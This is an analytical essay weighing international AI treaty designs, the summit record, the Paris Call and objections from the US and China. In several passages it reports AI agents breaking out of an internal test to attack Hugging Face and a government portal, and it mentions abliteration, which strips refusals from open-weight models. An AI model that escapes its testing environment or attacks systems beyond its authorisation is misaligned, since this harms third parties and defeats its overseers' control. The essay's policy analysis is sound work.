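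The opposite error is also possible, because a new method might produce a dangerous system with very little compute, or people might use existing models to design better ones. MIRI's draft mostly controls training because models available in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. That assumption has become much harder to defend. By October 2026, AI was writing over 80 percent of Anthropic's software, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*. Writing software is only part of research, but MIRI says that once models can automate much of AI development, a treaty must also control how people use them, which would require far more intrusive inspections.

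### A treaty that lets tests decide

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder design, a conditional AI safety treaty. It also starts from a compute threshold, but crossing the threshold triggers an examination instead of a ban. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and revise it as methods improve, so the proposal does not fix a number. The earlier proposals the paper reviews start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The lowest figure comes from a 2023 proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil.

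MIRI's draft would forbid a company outright from training a model with 10^25 FLOP. The conditional treaty would allow the training while an institute tested the model at intervals, with access to its inner workings. If the institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make sure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and management, and cloud providers would report how much compute their customers used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and the proposal describes participation by both the United States and China as necessary.

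A leader who doubts that AI is dangerous could sign this treaty more easily, because it imposes few burdens unless the tests find a danger. It also extends existing practice, since the American and British institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A treaty that allows training until a test reveals danger would depend on tests that nobody fully trusts. Scholefield and her co-authors acknowledge that a small change in the wording of a question can alter a result, and that testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The institutes could ask developers to prove that their models are safe, but developers would have to rely on much the same tests. The tests themselves would also have to be safe, since OpenAI's agents broke out during a test in the attack on Hugging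 Face.

Rival governments would also have to trust each other's testers. An institute may be able to carry out the most revealing tests only on models developed in its own country, so the United States would often have to rely on a Chinese institute's findings about a Chinese model. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors from both countries would avoid this problem, but each country would have to let a rival into its most sensitive laboratories.

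### Ban, pause or slower pace

Campaigners for a limit disagree about how much AI development to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories. They included former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen. The idea appeals to people well beyond one party, but signing does not require anyone to accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

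The institute also wants every country to act immediately rather than wait for a treaty. In September 2026 its president, Anthony Aguirre, called on governments to require companies to obtain a licence before developing or releasing a system, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and bar unsafe companies from national markets. He also demanded a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A small country could do little alone to slow an American company, but foreign developers would have a reason to change if a country with a large market barred unsafe products.

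Others want to pause advanced AI development in general, including work on systems that nobody regards as superintelligent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and also pause advanced AI development until the United States has federal safety rules, according to Common Dreams. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an international deal with China.

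The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to forbid particular dangers from AI through an international agreement, operating and enforceable by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the more than 200 signatories include ten Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the former presidents Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Mary Robinson of Ireland. They left open what the agreement should forbid, but Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, lists some of their examples, such as AI that launches nuclear weapons or copies itself without human involvement.

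States are very unlikely to meet that deadline. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, one of the most familiar candidates for a red line, for more than a decade. Yet on 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but activists said Russia and the United States had blocked stronger language.

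People inside the AI companies have mostly asked for less than a binding limit. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter sets no date or limit for slowing development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and that Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording.

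Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. When both men briefed the UN Security Council later that month, they called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Those requests are much weaker than a cap on training. They also place little burden on the companies until governments act, although a company that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its competitors.

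Miotti's claim that slowing down would do "nothing" to reduce the risk of extinction seems too strong. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt that could last decades, accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially by giving researchers more time, though they worry that five years may not be enough. A slowdown and a ban would also require many of the same enforcement measures, since governments cannot enforce either without knowing who is training large models.

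MIRI also sketches a gradual route to its proposed treaty. The American and Chinese leaders first issue a joint declaration, pledging not to use AI in certain ways and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments then set up secure lines between officials and warn each other before large training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after that. Other countries could meanwhile join the exchange of information, using reporting formats modelled on those that Washington and Beijing had already worked out. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would fit an early stage of this plan.

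## The case for rules made by many states

MIRI's draft treaty would let any country join, but would give the United States and China a veto over almost every decision. Kenya or Norway could reasonably object. An OpenAI agent breached a government health portal in Australia, which had no say in how the company tested its models, and an uncontrollable superintelligence would be just as dangerous to countries that didn't help build it. Supporters of rules made by many states want countries exposed to these risks to help write the rules.

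Advocates of rules made by many states disagree about what to do when a great power refuses to join. Some want the United Nations (UN) to lead, because nearly every state belongs to it and no other body can claim to speak for everyone whom AI affects. Others think that route is too slow and would begin with whichever governments are willing, hoping the United States and China join once the rules are working.

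Besides their moral argument, the UN's supporters make a practical one, that a limit on AI development can fail if even one country has not agreed to it, because a company could build its data centres there. They also argue that governments are more likely to enforce a rule they helped to write than one written by two rival powers. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

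### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four AI summits between 2023 and 2026 give a fair idea of what large groups of states will sign. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental. The signatories included the United States, China and India, but Russia did not attend.

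Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, acknowledged at the opening that nobody agreed on how, when or even whether the risks would appear, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. So the declaration required little of its signatories beyond studying the risks together, and they kept that promise. Yoshua Bengio has since led more than 100 experts in writing the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence for governments much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming.

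On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave the British and American institutes early access to several models. The arrangement stayed voluntary, so a company could release a model untested without breaking the law.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries, including the United States, met by video and signed the Seoul Declaration with the EU. China, India and Russia did not sign it. The next day ministers from 27 countries, including the United States and India, signed a longer statement with the EU. China took part in the ministers' meeting but didn't sign, and Russia was again absent.

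The ministers promised to work towards shared thresholds, meaning levels of risk that a model should not pass without adequate safeguards. This was a more specific promise than Bletchley's. One example was a model that gives real help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, but it ended without any shared thresholds.

Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also made commitments at Seoul. Each promised to publish which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. At least ten of the sixteen had published such a policy by March 2025. But every company chose its own limits, and no outside body could rule on whether it had kept to them. When 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in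 August 2025 of releasing a model before it had published enough about its safety tests, Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and little came of the accusation.

France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. People came from more than 100 countries, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*, but the meeting focused far more on investment and access than on danger. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reports that 61 countries were the first to sign a statement calling for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. China and India signed it, but Russia did not. The United States refused, and Vice President J.D. Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain also refused, but said this was because the text did too little on national security and on how global governance would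 work in practice.

The Paris summit produced no substantial safety commitments, though it did set up an observatory, run by the International Energy Agency, to track how much energy AI uses. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said it almost looked as if the organisers were trying to undo Bletchley. An open letter republished in TV BUS's *Frente a los riesgos, volver a poner la seguridad* quotes him and complains that the series of summits had moved from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact", the word India chose for its summit.

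That summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, China and India. Russia appears to have endorsed it too, which would make it the only text in the series with all four powers behind it. The American delegation had told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI, but it could sign the declaration because the text offered only voluntary initiatives. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), a research and advocacy group, expressed its disappointment in the headline *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), which refers to the organisers' name for the summit's seven themes. CeSIA wanted a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to set common red lines and check that states respect them.

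| Text | United States | China | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 2024 | Signed | Not a party | Not a party | Not a party |
| Seoul statement (ministers), 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Absent |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Apparently signed |

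No government gave up anything it wanted to keep by signing these texts. The most specific promise, on thresholds, came from a group that did not include China, and the text with the most signatures was among the weakest. Four summits are too few to establish a pattern, and the change of US president explains much of what happened in Paris. Still, the record does not suggest that a larger meeting would produce a stronger text.

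Defenders of the summit series can point to the institutions it left behind. After Seoul, the safety institutes formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Together with the scientific report, the network gives governments people who know how to test a model and can compare their methods. Any treaty on testing would need such people. Governments could have hired them without a summit, but fewer would probably have done so within two years.

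### What the United Nations can do

Every country can take part in the UN's work on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report on AI's opportunities and risks. Governments then discuss AI at the Dialogue, which is due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and again in New York in 2027.

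The panel and the Dialogue both have narrow mandates. Neither covers military uses of AI, so neither can address the danger that military AI could start or widen a war. The panel also may not tell governments which policies to adopt. A country such as Kenya or Uruguay, which cannot afford a large testing institute, may still find the panel valuable as a source of information independent of both the United States and China.

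The Assembly created the panel by consensus, but the vote on its 40 experts in February 2026 was not unanimous. China, Russia and 115 other states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach. The margin shows that most governments want the UN involved, but the country with the most advanced AI companies begins by rejecting the body that is supposed to establish the facts.

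China supports a leading role for the UN, as its officials told the Americans in Geneva in 2024. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for an international body under the UN and an equal voice for developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to share AI's benefits with poorer countries and to coordinate rules before countries' own rules became too different.

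China has clear interests of its own in the proposal. It has complained for years about American limits on chip sales, and many developing countries share its view that a few rich states should not control access to technology. An organisation based in Shanghai would also give China a strong position in setting the agenda. These interests do not make the proposal insincere, and the United States has likewise preferred institutions in which it has the most influence. The constraints China offers to accept for itself are a better test, and neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 proposal included a limit on training or a right for foreigners to inspect Chinese laboratories.

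The General Assembly can only make recommendations, but the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. The Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and heard from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. They asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, which the Council had the power to grant. Governments that met in Paris seven weeks later listed the Council's meeting among the foundations of their work but mentioned no decision from it.

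In 2004 the Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to protect its most dangerous models from theft, or to make it a crime to use them in attacks on hospitals and power grids. Scott Bessent has named the spread of such capabilities to non-state groups as a subject for talks with China, so the permanent members may share an interest in preventing it.

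A resolution like this would do little about the permanent members' own AI programmes, since the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto proposals they dislike. It would also conflict with the argument for legitimacy, because most countries have no vote in the Security Council, the UN body that can impose duties. Several states complained in 2004 that fifteen governments were legislating for the rest of the world, and India, which has no permanent seat, would have an obvious reason to make the same complaint about AI.

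A majority of states could instead write a treaty without waiting for the great powers. In 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which is legally binding on the states that join it. No nuclear-armed state has joined. A strict AI treaty made in the same way could likewise have no effect on American and Chinese companies.

António Guterres was more cautious when he convened governments in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026. He asked UN members to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risk. Barbados was a suitable place to argue that small countries should be heard, because it builds no frontier AI and will have no seat when Trump and Xi negotiate. But agreeing to discuss a framework does not commit anyone to adopting one, and Guterres's request left open whether it would be a treaty. He leaves office on 31 December, so his successor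 will have to decide how hard to push for it.

Supporters of the UN would say that international law usually begins this way. In 1992 governments agreed on a climate convention that set few firm obligations, and they added emission targets for rich countries five years later. A framework can give states a permanent place to meet, a shared vocabulary and a habit of reporting, and duties can follow when they become politically possible. The climate example also shows the drawback of this method, because emissions kept rising for decades while governments negotiated. Even the five years between the convention and the targets would be too long for people who expect superintelligence before 2031.

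### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

This kind of impatience motivates the second version of the case. On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and some of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reports that the meeting followed up on contacts between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The French presidency called it the first declaration to combine company commitments with an international response to the risks of frontier models. That description is generous, because sixteen companies had already made commitments at Seoul, but this time governments and companies signed the same text.

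In the first commitment of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, governments, researchers and developers say they will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will look particularly at cyberattacks, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

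This could be quite useful because developers now describe their tests in their own terms, and an outsider can seldom tell whether one company's "high" risk is worse than another's. If OpenAI and Mistral both reported how often a model helped with the same set of dangerous tasks, a health ministry could compare them. The signatories haven't yet said which tests they will use or who decides that a result is too sensitive to publish. A developer with an embarrassing result would have a motive to classify it as sensitive.

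In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know about. They also promise to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only as appropriate and consistent with existing practice. With these two qualifications, a company could turn away an evaluator and still claim to have kept its word.

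The promise on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to build mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them.

A switch helps only once the developer notices that something is wrong, which took OpenAI days in July. In the Call, developers only "recognize the importance" of watching for new capabilities in real time and don't promise to do it. The Call also doesn't say when a company must use the switch.

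The shutdown promise also covers only operations within a developer's control. Mistral and some other signatories publish the weights of certain models (the numbers that make a trained model work), and anyone who downloads them can run a copy that the developer cannot stop. Users can also alter the copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, a procedure called abliteration. Signatories acknowledge this risk and say that dealing with it must preserve the benefits of open models, but they have not settled how to do both.

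The third commitment is to share information and develop early warning systems. Governments and companies would agree on how to classify incidents and would promptly report serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents. They would also explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Governments separately promise confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without retaliation.

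OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Call, so the July attack is a good test of this part. Under a working version, Hugging Face could have sent a standard alert when it found the intruders, and every developer running agents at the time would have known to search its records. That might have saved several days. But the Call sets no deadline for reporting and names no office to receive the alert, so a company that waited a month would violate its spirit but possibly not its terms.

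### Who signed, and what CeSIA objects to

Governments have published two different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups, one of them Bengio's research organisation LawZero. The statement remained open to new endorsements.

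The Dutch government's version, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. All three countries had leaders at the meeting, so they may have signed shortly afterwards, or somebody may have copied the names from the attendance list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as an early supporter. The United States, China, Russia and India appear on neither list.

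The wording also changed slightly. In the Canadian copy, participants agree that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch government's copy and the French presidency's, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), add "verification". The addition is welcome for anyone who wants governments to check what companies report. The second commitment gives oversight to national authorities and calls for independent third-party evaluation, but it doesn't say who would accredit the evaluators or what they could inspect.

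*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's objection that the Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc also points out that it contains no shared limits on risk, so the gap left after Seoul is still open. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide a student through making a dangerous virus. The developer can disclose the result, put it in the public repository and release the model the same day. Unless a national authority forbids the release, the developer has not obviously broken the Call.

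The text comes closest to a binding rule where it commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. This only restates the duty to obey the law in countries that have demanding standards, and leaves signatories with nothing to comply with elsewhere. The government of the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, has not signed.

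Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for technology law at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that it "will never work" without regulators to follow it up. He based this on the industry's earlier voluntary promises. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement includes no timetable or sanctions.

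Macron's defenders can fairly reply that the Call was never meant to be a treaty, and that a treaty with shared limits would probably have attracted fewer of the companies that matter. The first signatories include two of the world's leading developers of frontier models, so the objection that the Call reaches nobody who builds them is too strong. But Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer are missing. The company commitments made at Seoul were broader, since Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu had all signed them.

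### Turning promises into a condition of sale

Signatory countries can reach companies that haven't signed by regulating what those companies sell. These countries have hundreds of millions of customers between them, and a developer that wants their business has to obey their laws wherever it is based. Charbel Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, argued for this in 2025, when he helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines. According to ABC Color's *Premios Nobel y científicos piden una institución internacional para poner límites* (2025), he wanted developers to show that their systems are safe before entering a market, as makers of medicines and nuclear plants must.

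Macron has moved towards the same idea, although the Paris Call itself sets no conditions on market access. He told the newspaper Les Echos that France would promote a European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to do likewise. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports his most specific proposal, that companies agree to be audited and certified before children can use their models. This would come under a separate charter, which he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to join. He described the whole effort as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI.

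If Europe extended advance certification from children's products to dangerous capabilities, it could make the evaluations promised in the Call a legal requirement. Google would then have to submit its models to the same tests as OpenAI, whether or not it signed the Call. The EU's AI Act already does part of this by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

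France cannot do this alone, since the EU makes most of the rules for its common market. Yet dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that no EU official appeared on the list of participants on 9 November, and raises the question of whether Macron was bypassing the union. Only three of the EU's 27 members signed at first. Macron would need the support of many of the others, including some that worry about falling further behind in AI.

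Companies could also respond by keeping their best models out of Europe, as Meta did with one of its models in 2024. European businesses would lose access while the developer went on training. The main weakness of a market rule as protection against loss of control is that a system can escape before anyone offers it for sale. Such a rule works better against misuse by customers, who need access to the product to do harm with it.

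### Whether the great powers would join later

Willing states expect the others to join eventually, and they have some reason to. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 but, at least according to the Dutch list, signed the Paris Call in 2026. The United States also refused in Paris but later signed in New Delhi. Britain's change is more encouraging, because it had complained that the 2025 statement was too vague about security and then accepted a text that said more about it. The United States signed a text that placed no obligation on it.

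Bessent took part in Macron's meeting but did not sign the Call. The next day he said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange methods for testing models before release. If the Paris signatories had a tested set of evaluations ready before that exchange, American officials might find it easier to use them than to invent their own, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic would already be reporting results in that format. The United States could adopt the method without endorsing the Call, and that would be enough for most practical purposes.

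China would be harder to bring in. The listed participants included no Chinese leader or company, and China was not a founding member of the network of institutes that the Call relies on. Beijing has long objected to rules that a few countries write and then present to everyone else. The longer the signatories develop their framework without Chinese scientists, the more it will look like another Western standard. The signatories could reduce this problem with little effort by inviting Chinese institutes into the technical work now, before asking Beijing to sign anything.

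BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the commitments can be without the two countries that lead in AI. Supporters would answer that even a small group of countries can produce something others need. An agreed way of classifying incidents would help the planned line between Washington and Beijing, which still has no such system. A shared repository would help countries that belong to no group. But neither would slow or stop a developer determined to go ahead.

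Britain plans to take the subject to the G20, whose members include all four of the powers missing from the Paris Call. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the Paris meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews. He wants to advance international standards while promoting AI's benefits, including in treating cancer and dementia. Combining the two may make the talks more acceptable to governments that dislike talk of restraint, but it also risks repeating the gradual shift in attention from AI's dangers to its benefits between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits.

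G20 leaders decide by consensus, so Washington could remove any passage that resembled global regulation, and their declarations create no legal duties. Britain would have a better chance with a narrow request, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could monitor models in different ways and still exchange what they learn about the risks. Her point would make such a request easier to accept.

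## The case against a binding agreement

The United States could strike any binding language on AI from a G20 declaration, and its officials have explained why they would. China speaks more favorably of international rules but has its own reasons to resist limits on development. Some executives and researchers think the danger is too speculative to justify a treaty, and other critics fear the enforcers more than the technology. People often conflate these objections, but answering one may not answer another.

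### The leader would lose its lead

Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States rejects "a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", by which he meant AI in general. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he welcomed international dialogue as long as it did not lead to global governance. He told other governments to legislate for their own people, as the United States would for its own. He said worries about AI's safety were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026).

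The attack on Hugging Face did not change this position. Kratsios had already rejected global governance in New Delhi in February, warning against "bureaucracies and centralised control" (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). He had taken the same position at the Security Council a year earlier (Lexington Institute, *Kratsios On AI*).

Trump's reason is competition with China. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins at AI wins overall, and that the United States was ahead "by a lot". If he is right that AI will decide which country is richest and strongest, China has little to offer that would be worth giving up the American lead.

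A limit that applied equally to the United States and China would still constrain the United States more, because American companies have more chips and money, and neither helps a company that has already reached the cap. The United States also has reason to fear that it would keep the agreement while China did not. An American company would struggle to hide a forbidden training run from its employees, the press and the courts, whereas the Chinese government has much more power to keep one secret.

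Trump may sign a domestic law on AI, but he has not indicated that he would sign a treaty. In November he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he didn't "mind guardrails" and would work on them with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. But he opposed any rule that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated this as an opening. Duster (2026), in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, had already reported in September that he was not against some guardrails, so the change was smaller than it seemed. Less than two weeks after the interview, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

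Supporters of a limit reply that a lead is worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. Trump can dismiss this because he doesn't believe AI could escape human control, so his argument depends heavily on that risk being small.

### Limits would freeze everyone else behind the leader

A country that agrees to stop while it is behind is also agreeing to stay behind. Beijing saw this danger in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for a global slowdown. In it, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

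Two days later Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". American security agencies had separately accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, and China's Commerce Ministry responded by accusing the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

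Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, told the Associated Press that the United States and China each want to stop the other from gaining a chokepoint over their technology. She asked "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants Chinese help with safety while restricting China's access to compute, and nobody on the American side has given a convincing answer.

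The Bulgarian news site Vesti, in *Китай отговори* (2026), reports Guo's reply as a rejection of the slowdown, although Guo did not say that China would refuse every limit. It adds that Beijing treats domestic regulation and the international race as separate matters and is not yet willing to accept outside restrictions on development. China's domestic rules are strict, so Trump was wrong to tell CBS that the country has "no guardrails". But the rules mainly protect political control and public security, and they do little to slow Chinese developers.

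China is more open to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that some major powers were seeking "digital hegemony", and he urged countries to promote open-source models, AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. Promoting these models would help countries that cannot afford to train their own, but it would also make a limit much harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

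Supporters of a treaty can answer part of China's complaint by changing the terms. MIRI's draft would let members sell AI chips to one another, so China could buy hardware that Washington now denies it. Both countries' companies would also face the same limit on training compute. American companies could keep using the better models they already have, but their larger stocks of chips would no longer help them extend their lead.

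The American and Chinese governments seem to have different agreements in mind. The Americans fear a low cap that would cancel their advantage in chips, while the Chinese fear a freeze that would leave the export controls in place. In principle, both might prefer a compromise to racing, perhaps one that eased the controls in stages as China accepted inspections, but neither government has proposed one.

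### The danger may be too uncertain to justify the cost

In September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told him over speakerphone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", Financial Express reports. Huang had complained on a podcast in January that respected people were doing real damage with end-of-the-world stories. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, trusts the companies' own controls. When the leading American developers promised audits and internal checks in September, he wrote that this should give people "more confidence" that the technology would work as intended (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)).

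Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adopted them slowly. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give governments time to adapt. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws faster, than restrict who may build powerful models.

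Opponents of a treaty argue that its costs are certain and its benefits speculative. MIRI's draft would stop companies from training larger general-purpose models, some of which might have helped to find new medicines. Nobody has measured the probability of the catastrophe that the treaty is meant to prevent. The 2023 survey of AI researchers recorded their opinions, and experts in a field can all be wrong about something that has never happened. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming, but security teams already know how to contain that kind of intrusion.

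Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who co-founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said in AsiaOne's report that talk of killer robots makes people think of science fiction when they should ask who authorised a machine to choose a target and "who answers for the result". A government could respond to her concern by clarifying legal responsibility for the AI that armies use now, without taking any view on superintelligence.

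Supporters of a limit usually reply that uncertainty is a poor reason to carry on when the worst outcome is permanent. An unnecessary limit would delay progress by some years, but if the sceptics are wrong and governments do nothing, there may be no later chance to correct the mistake. This is a strong argument for some precautions, but it doesn't show how many are needed. The same reasoning would justify banning almost any technology for which someone can imagine a catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe still matters, and the two camps disagree about that probability.

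Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote before the events of July 2026. The damage was limited, so those events don't refute their argument. But their optimism depends on developers taking ordinary precautions, and OpenAI failed to notice for days that its agents were attacking another company.

Huang's business interests are a reason to check his claims carefully. Data centres brought in $89 billion of the $96.2 billion that Nvidia earned in the quarter to 26 July, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). A cap on training compute would therefore threaten most of its sales. Amodei has interests too, because the chip controls he wants would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

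### Enforcement would concentrate power in a few governments

Enforcing a worldwide ban on building superintelligence would require knowing where all the large computers are, what they are used for, and which researchers might find a way around the limits. MIRI's draft agreement would go as far as putting the United States and China in charge of a system that inspects chip clusters and polices research.

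A government could misuse nearly all of these powers. It could call a critic's research dangerous, or use an inspection to steal a foreign company's designs. It could also secretly exempt its own army or intelligence service, so that only officials had the most capable AI. Citizens and smaller countries would find it very hard to challenge such a government. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting AI to a few organisations makes society more fragile, because one failure or theft can then do more harm.

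Kratsios was mostly defending innovation and national sovereignty when he told the Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". The broader concern about concentrated power would apply equally to an American agency with the same authority, and someone who believes that superintelligence is extremely dangerous can still share it.

Supporters of a limit answer that a race could concentrate power even more, by giving superintelligence to whichever company or government finishes first. Altman and Amodei, who run two of the companies in that race, both told the Security Council that no single company or country should hold that much power. MIRI's draft would forbid both governments and companies from building superintelligence. Inspectors could monitor data centres without monitoring ordinary people, since very few people own half a million dollars' worth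 of AI chips.

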